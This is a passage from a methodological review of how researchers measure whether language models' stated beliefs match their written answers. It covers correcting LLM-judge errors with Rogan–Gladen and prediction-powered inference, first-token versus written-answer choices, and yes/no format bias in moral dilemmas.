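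Human labels are the natural standard for BPC because whether a text expresses an opinion depends on how readers understand it. But people disagree (the alpha was 0.558), and the annotators in these studies are few and unrepresentative. Timoneda did the human coding alone, and the other studies relied on colleagues or graduate students. Disagreement can still be useful if researchers record it. When two of four readers find "Somewhat good job" in a text, reporting that share is more accurate than labeling the text a "match" or "mismatch".

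A trained classifier stays fixed, so anyone who keeps it can relabel the same texts years later, whereas a company may change or withdraw the model behind a commercial service. *Rethinking stance detection* also notes studies in which large language models did worse than other methods. However, a classifier needs labelled examples and can fail on unfamiliar material. Li and colleagues' classifier, for example, did much worse than GPT-5.6 on Chinese conversations.

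It is reasonable to let a judge label everything and have several people label a sample that contains plenty of mismatches. Mismatches are easy to produce from Yao and colleagues' opinion data, which have a separate response for every answer option to each question. For example, pairing the response for "Very good job" with the belief "Very bad job" should give a mismatch, which the judge ought to reject. People would still have to read the pairs, because some responses are too vague to contradict any option.

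### Two judges can share a mistake

The rate at which two judges agree limits how high their average accuracy can be, but it doesn't guarantee any accuracy. When they give different labels, at most one of them is right, so if they agree on a share $a$ of the texts, their average accuracy can't exceed $(1+a)/2$. Timoneda's judges agreed on 93.9 per cent of the texts, so their average accuracy is at most about 97 per cent. It could in principle be close to zero, because they could be wrong on every text where they agree.

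Two judges can agree often because they make the same errors, so high agreement does not show that they are accurate. Suppose each judge answers "Yes" or "No" and is right 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68$ per cent of the texts. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every text but are still wrong on 20 per cent. Even models from different companies could plausibly share errors, because they probably learn from much of the same text. *Rethinking stance detection* reports that the texts that language models get wrong are often those that human annotators find hard too, which would also make errors coincide.

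Timoneda's human coding offers a likely example. Before the main study, Timoneda scored 700 answers about abortion from an earlier GPT model, and the two judges later labelled the same answers. Both judges called 527 of them refusals, and they disagreed about another 28. Timoneda had given 208 of these 555 answers a 6 or a 7, a slight lean towards legal abortion, so both judges labelled as refusals at least 180 answers in which Timoneda had seen a lean. Timoneda regards the agreement as good because all the excluded answers were at or near the neutral score of 5. For a measure like BPC, however, missing a faint opinion could turn a match into a mismatch.

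On the 145 answers that the judges did score, their average correlated at 0.74 with the human scores and was within one point of them 78 per cent of the time. Both judges scored lower than the human coder, GPT-5.5 by 0.68 points and Claude Opus 4.8 by 0.40. Timoneda attributes this to the scoring guide, which places "legal with limits" answers lower than the human coder did. Averaging the judges could not remove an error that both had taken from the same guide. Claude Opus 4.8 alone was within one point of the human score 90 per cent of the time, more often than the average was. The test covers one model and one topic, and none of the answers argued for restricting abortion, so it doesn't show how reliable the judges are on that half of the scale.

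Instructions can also change how much judges agree. In a separate analysis, Timoneda had them score replies to users who were stating their views on abortion. Under the first scoring guide, pushing back on the user counted as leaning away from the user's side. When a reply argued for exceptions to a user who wanted none, one judge gave it a 6 for opposing the user and the other gave it a 3 for still favouring restrictions. The judges' scores had a correlation of −0.17 in this pilot. Timoneda then had them score only the position each reply ended on, and the correlation was 0.73 in a new sample of 30 replies. The new rule is sensible, but the judges would probably have agreed just as well if Timoneda had told them to give a 6 to every reply that argued for exceptions to a user who wanted none.

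## How far can judge errors distort the score, and can they be corrected?

A judge can reject a response that expresses the reported belief, which lowers BPC, or accept one that does not, which raises it. These errors cancel out only by chance. If researchers know how often the judge makes each error, they can write the expected raw score in terms of the true score, then solve for an estimate of the true score.

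Let $\theta$ be the true consistency, the share of outputs in which human readers would find the reported belief in the response. Let $q_1$ be the judge's sensitivity and $q_0$ its specificity. True matches make up a share $\theta$ of the outputs, and the judge accepts a share $q_1$ of them. Mismatches make up the other $1-\theta$, and the judge wrongly accepts $1-q_0$ of those. The expected raw score is therefore

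$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Suppose that $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$. These rates are assumed, because Yao and colleagues did not measure them for their opinion judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same pair in its simulations. The formula becomes $p = 0.3 + 0.6\,\theta$.

| True consistency | Expected raw score |
|---|---|
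| 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.90 |

A completely inconsistent model would still score 0.3, and a perfectly consistent one would score only 0.9. The raw score is too high when the true consistency is below $(1-q_0)/(2-q_0-q_1)$, which is 0.75 here, and too low when it is above. Judge errors also shrink the differences between models, so two models 10 points apart in true consistency would differ by only 6 points in raw score.

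### Running the calculation backwards

Solving the formula for $\theta$ gives

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to judges. Under the assumed rates, GPT-2 Large's raw BPC of 0.627 after GDPO becomes $0.327/0.6 = 0.545$, and its 0.404 after SFT becomes $0.104/0.6 = 0.173$, so GDPO's lead grows from 0.223 to 0.372.

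The corrected score depends heavily on the assumed rates, and other scores in the same experiment suggest that the judge's assumed rejection rate for mismatches, 0.7, is wrong for at least some outputs. With only a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-2 Large scored 0.162 and Pythia 0.058 on the American questions. Both scores are below 0.3, the minimum possible under that assumption, so the correction would give the models negative consistency. For Pythia to score 0.058, the judge must have rejected at least about 94 per cent of its mismatches. Many of these outputs were probably garbled, which would make them easy to reject.

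If specificity were 0.942 for every model and sensitivity still 0.9, the correction would raise the scores of 0.627 and 0.404 to about 0.68 and 0.41 instead of lowering them. So without measured error rates, we can't tell whether the published BPC figures are too high or too low.

No correction is possible when $q_0 + q_1 = 1$, because the judge then accepts matches and mismatches equally often and the denominator is zero. Very low sensitivity causes a related problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies judges that look for failures in AI agents handling transactions, uses a sensitivity of about 0.2 as an illustration. Even if such a judge never raised a false alarm, the true failure rate would be five times the reported one. If it reported no failures, human checks would be needed to put a limit on the true rate.

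### How precise is the corrected score?

Researchers have to estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ from a calibration set, a sample of outputs that both people and the judge have labelled. With $n$ test outputs, $m_0$ labelled mismatches and $m_1$ labelled matches, the variance of the estimate is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \hat\theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

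Yao and colleagues' smaller American test set has 1,843 items. Suppose people also label 100 matches and 100 mismatches. The three terms in the brackets for the corrected score of 0.545 are as follows.

| Source of uncertainty | Term | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity, from 100 mismatches | 0.000435 | 52% |
| Sensitivity, from 100 matches | 0.000267 | 32% |
| Raw score, from 1,843 test outputs | 0.000127 | 15% |

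Dividing their sum by $0.6^2$ gives a variance of 0.0023, so the 95 per cent interval is $0.545 \pm 0.094$, or about 0.45 to 0.64. Most of this variance comes from uncertainty about specificity, so running the judge on even an unlimited number of outputs would narrow the interval only to ±0.087. The last term may be somewhat too small because the 1,843 items come from at most 469 survey questions and are not fully independent.

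For small calibration sets, Lee and colleagues recommend adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure when estimating each rate, along with a few other small adjustments. With these changes, the interval in this example runs from 0.449 to 0.642, almost the same as the simple one.

How researchers divide the human labels between matches and mismatches matters more. The score of 0.173 has an interval of ±0.13, and uncertainty about the judge's specificity accounts for 90 per cent of the score's variance because most of the outputs are mismatches. Lee and colleagues' rule would assign 144 of 200 labels to mismatches and 56 to matches, which would narrow the interval to about ±0.11.

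People could instead read 200 randomly chosen outputs and count the matches. With a true consistency of 0.545, this would give an interval of ±0.069, so the corrected judge is less precise than the human labels alone. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 for the Rogan–Gladen estimate to be more precise. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested was good enough on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark. The main advantage of correcting a judge is that researchers can label one calibration set and use it for every model, provided the judge's error rates are the same for all of them.

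### Why comparing two models is harder

The denominator $q_0 + q_1 - 1$ is a standard measure of a test's quality, Youden's $J$. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth. When models A and B share one correction, the estimated difference between them is

$$\hat\theta_A - \hat\theta_B = \frac{p_A - p_B}{J}$$

Dividing by $J$ restores a real difference that the judge has shrunk. It also enlarges any false difference that arises because the judge treats the two models' texts unequally. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the error that results from measuring the judge's rates on model B and using them to correct model A:

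$$\text{bias} = \frac{\theta_A\,(q_{1,A}-q_{1,B}) - (1-\theta_A)(q_{0,A}-q_{0,B})}{J_B}$$

A $J_B$ of 0.6 multiplies the effect of the mismatch in error rates by 1.7, and a $J_B$ of 0.1 multiplies it by ten. More labels from model B would not reduce this bias.

Fiedler tested the method on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in academic subjects. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions. Two judges then read the models' reasoning, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the right option. According to the answer key, Gemma 3's accuracy in biology was 76.6 per cent and Qwen 2.5's was 71.8 per cent.

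| Estimate of Gemma 3's lead | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.048 | +0.048 |
| Raw scores | −0.127 | −0.115 |
| Correction measured on Qwen only | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) | −0.218 (−0.341 to −0.117) |
| Separate correction for each model | −0.002 (−0.635 to +0.528) | −0.066 (−0.641 to +0.346) |

The raw scores already favoured the wrong model. The shared correction made the error about 2.2 times as large with Mistral Large as the judge and 1.6 times as large with Gemma 4 31B, and both of its intervals excluded the true value. Both judges accepted about 98 per cent of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 75 per cent of Gemma 3's. They were also poor at spotting wrong reasoning, so $J$ for Gemma 3 was 0.09 with one judge and 0.18 with the other. Separate corrections gave intervals that included the true value but were too wide to be useful.

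Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model and the difference between the two values, $\Delta J$, with an interval. In biology the intervals for $\Delta J$ were far from zero, which was a clear warning against the shared correction. In mathematics the warning was weaker because the intervals included zero. The two models were practically tied in mathematics, yet with Mistral Large as the judge, the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 0.089, with an interval that excluded a tie. An interval for $\Delta J$ that includes zero may mean only that the calibration set was too small to detect the difference.

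The same problem could affect the comparison of GDPO with SFT. In the table below, sensitivity is still 0.9 for both models, but the assumed specificity varies.

| Specificity for GDPO texts | Specificity for SFT texts | Corrected GDPO | Corrected SFT | GDPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.17 | +0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.01 | +0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.29 | +0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.29 | +0.03 |
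| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.38 | −0.06 |

GDPO's lead over SFT would reverse only if the judge wrongly accepted half of the GDPO model's mismatches but a tenth of the SFT model's. That is a gap in specificity of 0.4, and the largest gap Fiedler found across four subjects and two judges was 0.16. GDPO therefore probably did improve consistency, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain. Smaller differences are much less certain. For example, DPO's raw lead of 0.037 over SFT would disappear if the judge's specificity were only a few points lower for DPO texts than for SFT texts.

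### Using human labels from every model

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the score without estimating sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of a model's outputs, and researchers calculate how far the judge's average verdict on that sample differs from the human average. They then subtract this difference from the judge's score on the rest. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the formula for an average, which in the notation used here is

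$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{PPI}} = p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\hat{z}_j - z_j\right)$$

Here $\hat{z}_j$ is the judge's verdict on labelled output $j$, $z_j$ is the human verdict, and both are 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. Suppose people label 200 extra outputs from the GDPO model and find 109 matches, while the judge counts 125. The judge's match rate is too high by 16/200, or 0.08, so the corrected score is $0.627 - 0.08 = 0.547$.

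A refinement called PPI++ chooses how much weight to give the judge:

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{PPI++}} = \bar{z} + \lambda\,(p - \bar{p})$$

where $\bar{z}$ and $\bar{p}$ are the human and judge averages on the labelled sample. With $\lambda = 1$ this is ordinary PPI, and with $\lambda = 0$ it ignores the judge. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, show how to choose $\lambda$ from the data, so that a poor judge gets little weight. The estimate is then essentially never less precise than the human labels alone.

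For the GDPO score, under the assumed error rates, the methods compare as follows.

| Method, with 200 human labels | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±0.094 |
| Human labels alone | ±0.069 |
| PPI | ±0.063 |
| PPI++ | ±0.056 |

PPI++ makes 200 labels as informative as about 305 would be without it, a useful but modest gain given that the judge reads over 1,800 outputs. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that, for large samples, PPI is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen if the judge is imperfect but better than chance. In their tests on Chatbot Arena data, with human votes available for a tenth of the comparisons, the 90 per cent intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide for Rogan–Gladen.

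This correction needs separate labels for each model because the judge's excess depends on the share of matches, which differs between the two models. The excess measured on the SFT model would be $0.404 - 0.173 = 0.231$. Subtracting that from the GDPO score would give 0.396 instead of 0.545, even though the judge's sensitivity and specificity were the same for both models. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it stays valid when the share of matches changes, as long as the error rates stay the same. PPI++ also needs separate labels for each model. Fiedler shows that adapting it to reuse one model's labels for another turns it into the Rogan–Gladen formula.

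Separate labels seem worth collecting for BPC. With 200 from each model and the assumed rates, the interval for the difference between GDPO and SFT would be about ±0.07, easily narrow enough to confirm a lead of 0.37. The corrected difference between DPO and SFT would be only about 0.06 and would remain in doubt.

The labelled sample must be random, and researchers must not use it to improve the judge's prompt, because the judge would then look better on those outputs than on the rest. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions of PPI require researchers to fix the sampling scheme in advance. Researchers who choose which outputs to label based on earlier results need a version designed for that.

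PPI++ only partly corrected the biology result. It correctly ranked Gemma 3 ahead, but by 0.149 and 0.137 instead of 0.048. With judges this poor, PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled sample, so both estimates were probably off because that same sample happened to be unrepresentative.

Model judges can need correction even when they agree well with people. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) had six models score 860 essays by students learning English, on four topics, and averaged their scores. Human raters gave all four topics nearly the same average, between 3.06 and 3.15 out of 5. The models' scores agreed substantially with the human ones (weighted kappa 0.66), but were 0.15 points too high on one topic and 0.06 too low on another. A standard test on the models' scores found a highly significant difference between topics. After a correction by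 prediction-powered inference (PPI) with 30 human scores per topic, the difference was no longer significant. Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 different samples of essays, and the corrected test found a false difference in 5 per cent of them, as designed.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per group. That would be too few for most comparisons of BPC, since 30 labels alone give an interval of about ±0.18 for a score near 0.5.

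### More than two verdicts

Sensitivity and specificity are enough to describe the errors of a judge that answers only "Yes" or "No". If the judge can also call a response non-committal, researchers need a confusion matrix, a table of how often the judge gives each verdict for each true class. These rates are again assumed.

| Judge's verdict | True match | True mismatch | Truly non-committal |
|---|---|---|---|
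| Match | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Mismatch | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Non-committal | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Call this matrix $C$. If $\boldsymbol\theta$ lists the true shares of the three classes and $\mathbf{p}$ lists the shares of the judge's verdicts, then

$$\mathbf{p} = C\boldsymbol\theta, \qquad \hat{\boldsymbol\theta} = C^{-1}\mathbf{p}$$

If a model's outputs are 60 per cent matches, 15 per cent mismatches and 25 per cent non-committal, the judge's labels would give 63, 14.5 and 22.5 per cent. For a second model, with true shares of 45, 5 and 50 per cent, they would give 56, 9 and 35 per cent. The judge overstates matches more for the model that hedges more, which shrinks a 15-point gap in matches to 7 points. Multiplying the judge's shares by $C^{-1}$ recovers the true ones.

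This example also shows that a judge's specificity can differ between models even when its error rates for each type of text are the same for both. If non-committal responses count as mismatches, specificity is about 0.78 for the first model and 0.72 for the second, because the judge accepts hedged texts more readily than contradictory ones and the second model hedges more. Any training method that changes how often a model hedges could therefore invalidate a shared two-class correction. A three-class correction would remain valid if the judge's rates within each class stayed the same.

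More classes require more labels because there are more error rates to estimate, rising from six separate rates with three classes to thirty with six. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that sorted 1,000 papers into six grades and used the middle grades too often. It put about 312 papers in "Weak Accept", where 250 belonged. The correction, based on 200 labelled papers, lowered the average estimate to 264.5 but made the standard error about five times as large.

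Judge errors are hardest to correct for rare opinions. If 8 per cent of a model's texts express "Very bad job", a random sample of 200 contains only about 16 of them. Researchers could label extra examples or merge neighbouring classes, although merging would hide some errors, as it did with the film ratings. Both forms of the correction adjust only the totals, so they don't identify which individual verdicts are wrong.

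### What a report must include

Others could supply the missing human labels for Yao and colleagues' opinion task by having people read a sample of outputs from each model. Fiedler and Arawjo both give checklists for reporting judge scores. Applied to BPC, they suggest that a report should include:

- the number of outputs from each model and the number that received each verdict, with non-committal responses separate;
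- the judge's exact version, prompt and settings, including whether it saw the reported belief;
- how the researchers chose the outputs for human labelling, how many came from each model, and whether they used any of them to adjust the prompt;
- a table of human labels against judge verdicts for each model, from which readers can calculate sensitivity, specificity, $J$ and $\Delta J$;
- who labelled the outputs, how often they agreed and how the researchers settled disagreements;
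- the corrected score, the method used, and an interval that covers uncertainty from both the test outputs and the human labels;
- for comparisons, whether the models shared a correction, and an interval for the difference between them.

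## Do models write the answer they select?

In the outputs that BPC scores, the model writes its reported belief as text. Many researchers instead infer a model's choice without having it write an answer. Before a model writes anything, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come first. Researchers can compare the probabilities of the option letters at that point and record the most likely letter as the model's choice. This is quick and takes little compute. Durmus and colleagues' survey work is one example.

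In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested whether the letter chosen this way matched the answer the model then wrote. They gave six chat models 414 survey questions about public issues, asking each question ten times with the options in a different order. The most likely letter differed from the written answer in 66.2 per cent of cases for Llama-2-7b-Chat and 13.3 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter version. These models are long out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

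One cause of the mismatch is refusal. Llama-2-7b-Chat refused to answer up to half of the questions, and even when a model is about to write "I cannot", one option letter still has a higher probability than the others. Another cause is the opening words of an answer. Suppose a model begins with "Sure" 96 per cent of the time, "C" 2 per cent and "A" 1 per cent. The first-token method compares only the option letters, so it records C, although the model may go on to choose A after "Sure".

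The third cause was the prompt. One version showed the format with a dummy question answered "C". With this prompt, the first-token method recorded C for Llama-2-70b-Chat about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent under a plain instruction to start with a letter. The written answers were spread much more evenly. When the researchers replaced "C" in the example with "A/B/C", the choices moved towards A and B.

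### Reading the choice from the text

Comparing letters with written answers requires a way to tell which option a text selects. Wang and colleagues labelled 2,070 responses by hand and tested several methods on a subset they had set aside.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, no worked examples | 35% |
| Searching for the option's letter or wording | 55% |
| Mistral 7B, four worked examples | 72% |
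| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on 80 labelled responses | 96% |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on 1,000 labelled responses | 99% |

The increase from 72 to 96 per cent took only eighty labels, a few hours' work. The task is easier than judging BPC, though, because these responses usually name the option somewhere. The test responses also came from the same models as the training responses.

In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested whether such classifiers work on other material. Classifiers trained on Llama 2's and Mistral's answers to a knowledge test were at least 99 per cent accurate on answers from Gemma, which were not in the training data, although Gemma's answers had a very regular form. Classifiers trained on opinion answers also did well on the knowledge answers, except on Llama 2's when the options included refusing and not knowing, where accuracy fell to about 88 per cent.

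The same experiments suggest that the written answer is more reliable when it differs from the first token. On the knowledge test, Gemma 7B scored 50.8 per cent by its written answers but 30.2 per cent by its first tokens, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Written answers also changed less when the researchers shuffled the options. The choice of method hardly mattered for Mistral 7B, whose first token and text disagreed in only 10 per cent of cases. A consistency score that took the report from first-token probabilities could therefore count errors in reading the model's choice as contradictions by the model.

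### Separating an opinion from the pull of the answer format

Even when a model writes its answer, its "yes" or "no" can depend on how the question is worded. Suppose someone asks a model whether it approves of stealing a drug to save a life and, in a separate conversation, whether it opposes doing so. A model with a settled view should answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other, but models often answer "no" to both or "yes" to both.

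Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, looked for the cause of this. It is hard to isolate because "no" is a verdict, a particular word and, usually, the second of the two options in the prompt. Huang tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on twenty moral dilemmas, in 23 configurations with different amounts of reasoning and about 1.35 million separate calls. In each dilemma, one action breaks a moral rule for the greater good and the other keeps to the rule. Models often refused to answer two veterinary dilemmas, so the main results cover the other eighteen.

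Let $p_+$ be the probability that the model endorses the greater-good course when "yes" stands for that course, as in the "approve" question. Let $p_-$ be the probability that it endorses the same course when "no" stands for it, as in the "oppose" question. Then

$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

$z$ estimates the model's stance, from −1 (always favors the rule) to +1 (always favors the greater good). $b$ measures how much the answer format influences the model's answer. Three invented models show how the two differ.

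| Model | "Yes" to "approve?" | "Yes" to "oppose?" | Stance $z$ | Pull $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the course, ignores the format | 90% | 10% | +0.8 | 0 |
| Always answers "no" | 0% | 0% | 0 | −1 |
| Leans against the course and towards "no" | 10% | 50% | −0.4 | −0.4 |

An auditor who asked only the "approve" question would think the second model firmly rejected the course, while one who asked only the "oppose" question would think it supported the course.

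To separate the word from its position, Huang repeated both questions with "no" printed before "yes". If $d_{\mathrm{yf}}$ is the pull with "yes" first and $d_{\mathrm{nf}}$ the pull with "no" first, then

$$d_{\mathrm{yf}} = \underbrace{\tfrac12(d_{\mathrm{yf}} - d_{\mathrm{nf}})}_{\text{position}} + \underbrace{\tfrac12(d_{\mathrm{yf}} + d_{\mathrm{nf}})}_{\text{word}}$$

Reversing the order of the options changes the sign of a bias towards the first or last option, but leaves a bias towards "yes" or "no" unchanged.

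This still doesn't separate a tendency to say the word "yes" from a tendency to give an affirmative verdict, since the model gives that verdict by saying "yes". Huang therefore had the models answer with a letter. In half of the prompts A meant yes and B meant no, and in the other half the meanings were swapped. Combined with the two questions and the two orders, this gives eight versions. Huang uses the term "verdict attachment" for a model's remaining tendency to affirm whatever it is asked, regardless of which letter means yes and where it appears.

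Results from two models with reasoning turned off show why the extra versions matter. A negative number means a bias towards "no", the last option or the letter B.

| Pull | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, in yes/no questions | −0.91 | −0.08 |
| Part due to the word | −0.70 | −0.03 |
| Part due to the position | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Towards the affirmative verdict, with letters | +0.04 | +0.42 |
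| Towards a letter | −0.40 | −0.12 |

Sonnet 4.5 strongly favoured the word "no" and somewhat favoured whichever option came last. Printing "no" first makes these biases oppose each other, which should reduce the total from −0.91 to about −0.49. Replacing the words with letters introduced a bias towards B. The exact figures for Sonnet 4.5 are less certain than they look because Huang's program could not read many of its answers.

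Luna would have passed an ordinary audit because its overall pull was indistinguishable from zero. But with letters as labels, it leaned towards the affirmative verdict more than any other model. The lean was almost as large when Huang used numbers or plus and minus signs instead. If the pulls add up, Luna must also have had a pull towards the word "no" that roughly cancelled its lean towards the affirmative verdict.

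However, the +0.42 seems to depend on the verbs "approve" and "oppose", which may not be exact opposites for a model without a clear preference. When Huang later replaced them with two fuller questions, each asking about one of the two courses of action, Luna's verdict attachment fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, and the intervals included zero. It would therefore be a mistake to describe Luna as tending to say yes.

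### Why the format matters most on close questions

Every configuration had at least one pull whose interval excluded zero, but its effect depended on how settled the model's view was. Huang measured this view separately by having the models rate how acceptable each course was on numerical scales, in 24 versions. The stance $\theta$ is the average rating of the greater-good course minus that of the alternative, on a scale from −1 to +1. Huang then fitted

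$$p_\pm = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same function as in the DPO loss, $m$ is the strength of the pull and $s$ describes how gradually the model moves from one answer to the other. Take $m = s = 0.2$. On a dilemma where the model is evenly divided, with $\theta = 0$, the two probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, a gap of 0.46. With $\theta = 0.8$ they are 0.99 and 0.95, a gap of 0.04. The same model looks badly biased on the first dilemma and almost unbiased on the second.

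A model can therefore look unbiased only because the questions were easy for it. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to evenly divided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and still showed almost no bias towards a particular word, which is good evidence of robustness. Gemini 3 Flash was close to evenly divided on only three, and the fit suggests that it had two strong biases, towards "no" and towards the first option, that offset each other.

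Reasoning before answering helped some models. It moved Sonnet 4.5's overall pull 0.70 closer to zero. With more reasoning, Luna's overall pull stayed near −0.08, but its verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.22. The highest reasoning setting almost removed Sonnet 4.6's pull towards a position, but not its pull towards a word. When asked for reasoning at the low setting, Sonnet 4.6 produced none in 96.5 per cent of calls.

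### What the models wrote in their own words

Huang also removed the answer options. The models read the story and the two courses of action, and had to say in their own words which one they would take. Judges from two model families then labelled each response as favouring the greater good, favouring the rule, or making no clear commitment. This part covered 21 configurations and 23,035 responses.

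Both judges found a commitment in 97.5 per cent of the responses. They gave the same label 99.3 per cent of the time, and all 159 disagreements were about whether the model had committed itself. In the 22,471 responses where both saw a commitment, they always named the same course. A human coder who checked 120 deliberately difficult cases almost always agreed with the judges about which course a response favoured, but agreed less often about whether it favoured either (88 per cent of the time with one judge and 78 per cent with the other).

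For each configuration, Huang correlated the stance in the free text with the stance from the numerical ratings across the dilemmas. The median correlation was 0.87, and it was the same for the yes/no answers after averaging had cancelled their biases. So these models generally write the answer they select, if the selection is averaged over balanced versions of the question. A single "yes" or "no" from Sonnet 4.5 would not reliably indicate the stance in its text.

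This is an easy test compared with BPC, for several reasons:

- The prompt named two courses and told the model to choose one. A 97.5 per cent commitment rate under that instruction is no forecast for a model that may hedge.
- The courses were opposed, so the judges never had to tell "Somewhat good job" from "Very good job", which is where judges make many of their errors.
- The dilemmas ranged from ones where the models mostly kept to the rule to ones where they mostly broke it. A wide range like this raises a correlation.
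- The text, the ratings and the yes/no answers came from separate calls. The correlation compares averages and does not show how often a particular response contradicts a particular report. It would also miss a constant shift towards the rule.

### How survey researchers should collect answers

Researchers who use models to simulate survey respondents must also choose how to get one option from each simulated person. *Survey Response Generation* compares eight ways of doing this, using ten open-weight models and 32 million simulated answers. The models received a description of a real respondent and predicted that person's answer, mostly about voting in the United States or Germany.

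The table shows how consistently models with 32 to 70 billion parameters answered when the options were reordered or given letters, measured by Fleiss' kappa. The last column shows how much better each method predicted individual votes in the 2025 German election than first-token probabilities did, measured by F1 (from 0 to 1) and averaged over all the models.

| Method | Kappa | Gain in F1 |
|---|---|---|
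| Probabilities of the first token | 0.27 | – |
| The same, after the fixed words "My answer is" | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| The same, with only valid options allowed | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Model writes one valid option | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Model writes its reasoning, then one valid option | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Model writes a percentage for every option | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Model writes freely, then classifies its own text | 0.76 | 0.18 |
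| Model writes freely, then turns its text into percentages | 0.69 | 0.18 |

First-token probabilities did worst on both measures. Supplying the opening words of the answer, to keep the model from starting with "Sure", barely helped, and the gain in F1 was not statistically significant. Free text gave stable answers, but so did making the model write one of the options, which took far less computing. Having the model write a percentage for every option was the most reliable way across the surveys to match the distribution of answers within a group of people.

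These results measure agreement with real people, so they don't show whether a model's selected option matches its own free text. The researchers collected both kinds of answer for the same simulated respondents, and comparing them directly would be useful. The comparison would need a separate judge, because each model classified its own text in this experiment.

### Do open questions reveal different values?

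The dispute about closed and open questions goes back to *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, which tested models on the 62 political propositions of the Political Compass Test. Most models did not pick an option unless the prompt forced them to. Of 100 answers that picked no option, 95 included a statement that the model could not have an opinion, although 22 of the 100 argued for one side.

The main comparison tested GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B on 62 propositions in two formats. The models had to either select an option or write a text, such as a blog post, that clearly agreed or disagreed. Each format had ten slightly different prompts. GPT-3.5 agreed with 19 of the propositions in most of the multiple-choice versions but disagreed with them in most of the written ones, and Mistral did the same for 23. GPT-4 classified the texts and matched human labels on 199 of 200 of them, so classification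 errors can't explain the gap.

No proposition went the other way, from disagreement to agreement. This one-sidedness makes it doubtful that the models were revealing different opinions in their essays. They may have had a general tendency to choose "agree" when selecting options or to disagree when writing, much like the tendencies Huang measured. Asking about the opposite of each proposition would have helped to distinguish these explanations. A model that wrote against both "The rich are too highly taxed" and its negation would be showing a tendency to disagree, not a view on tax. The researchers also report that the written answers were more right-leaning and libertarian, but this could be a side effect of which propositions are worded in a left-leaning or authoritarian way.

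Rephrasing the request without changing its format also led GPT-3.5 to contradict itself, on 23 propositions in its multiple-choice answers and 13 in its written answers. Some of the difference between multiple-choice and written answers may therefore be due to this sensitivity to phrasing.

Later evidence is mixed. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) review it in *GYROval* before presenting their own test of cultural values. They cite one group that found multiple-choice survey answers were close to random once it corrected for the order and labels of the options, and another that found cultural differences became stronger without fixed options. A third group found models fairly consistent across the two formats. They also cite STONIC, a test in which the median correlation between a model's answers to a values questionnaire and its free-text completions of everyday situations was 0.04,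 based on 14 cases.

That figure probably differs from Huang's 0.87 because the two studies compared different things. Huang gave a model the same dilemmas in every format and averaged over many versions. STONIC compared general statements about values with specific situations, so the content changed along with the format. It also used only open-weight models. This suggests that changing the content affects consistency more than changing the format, but only an experiment that varied the two separately could confirm it.

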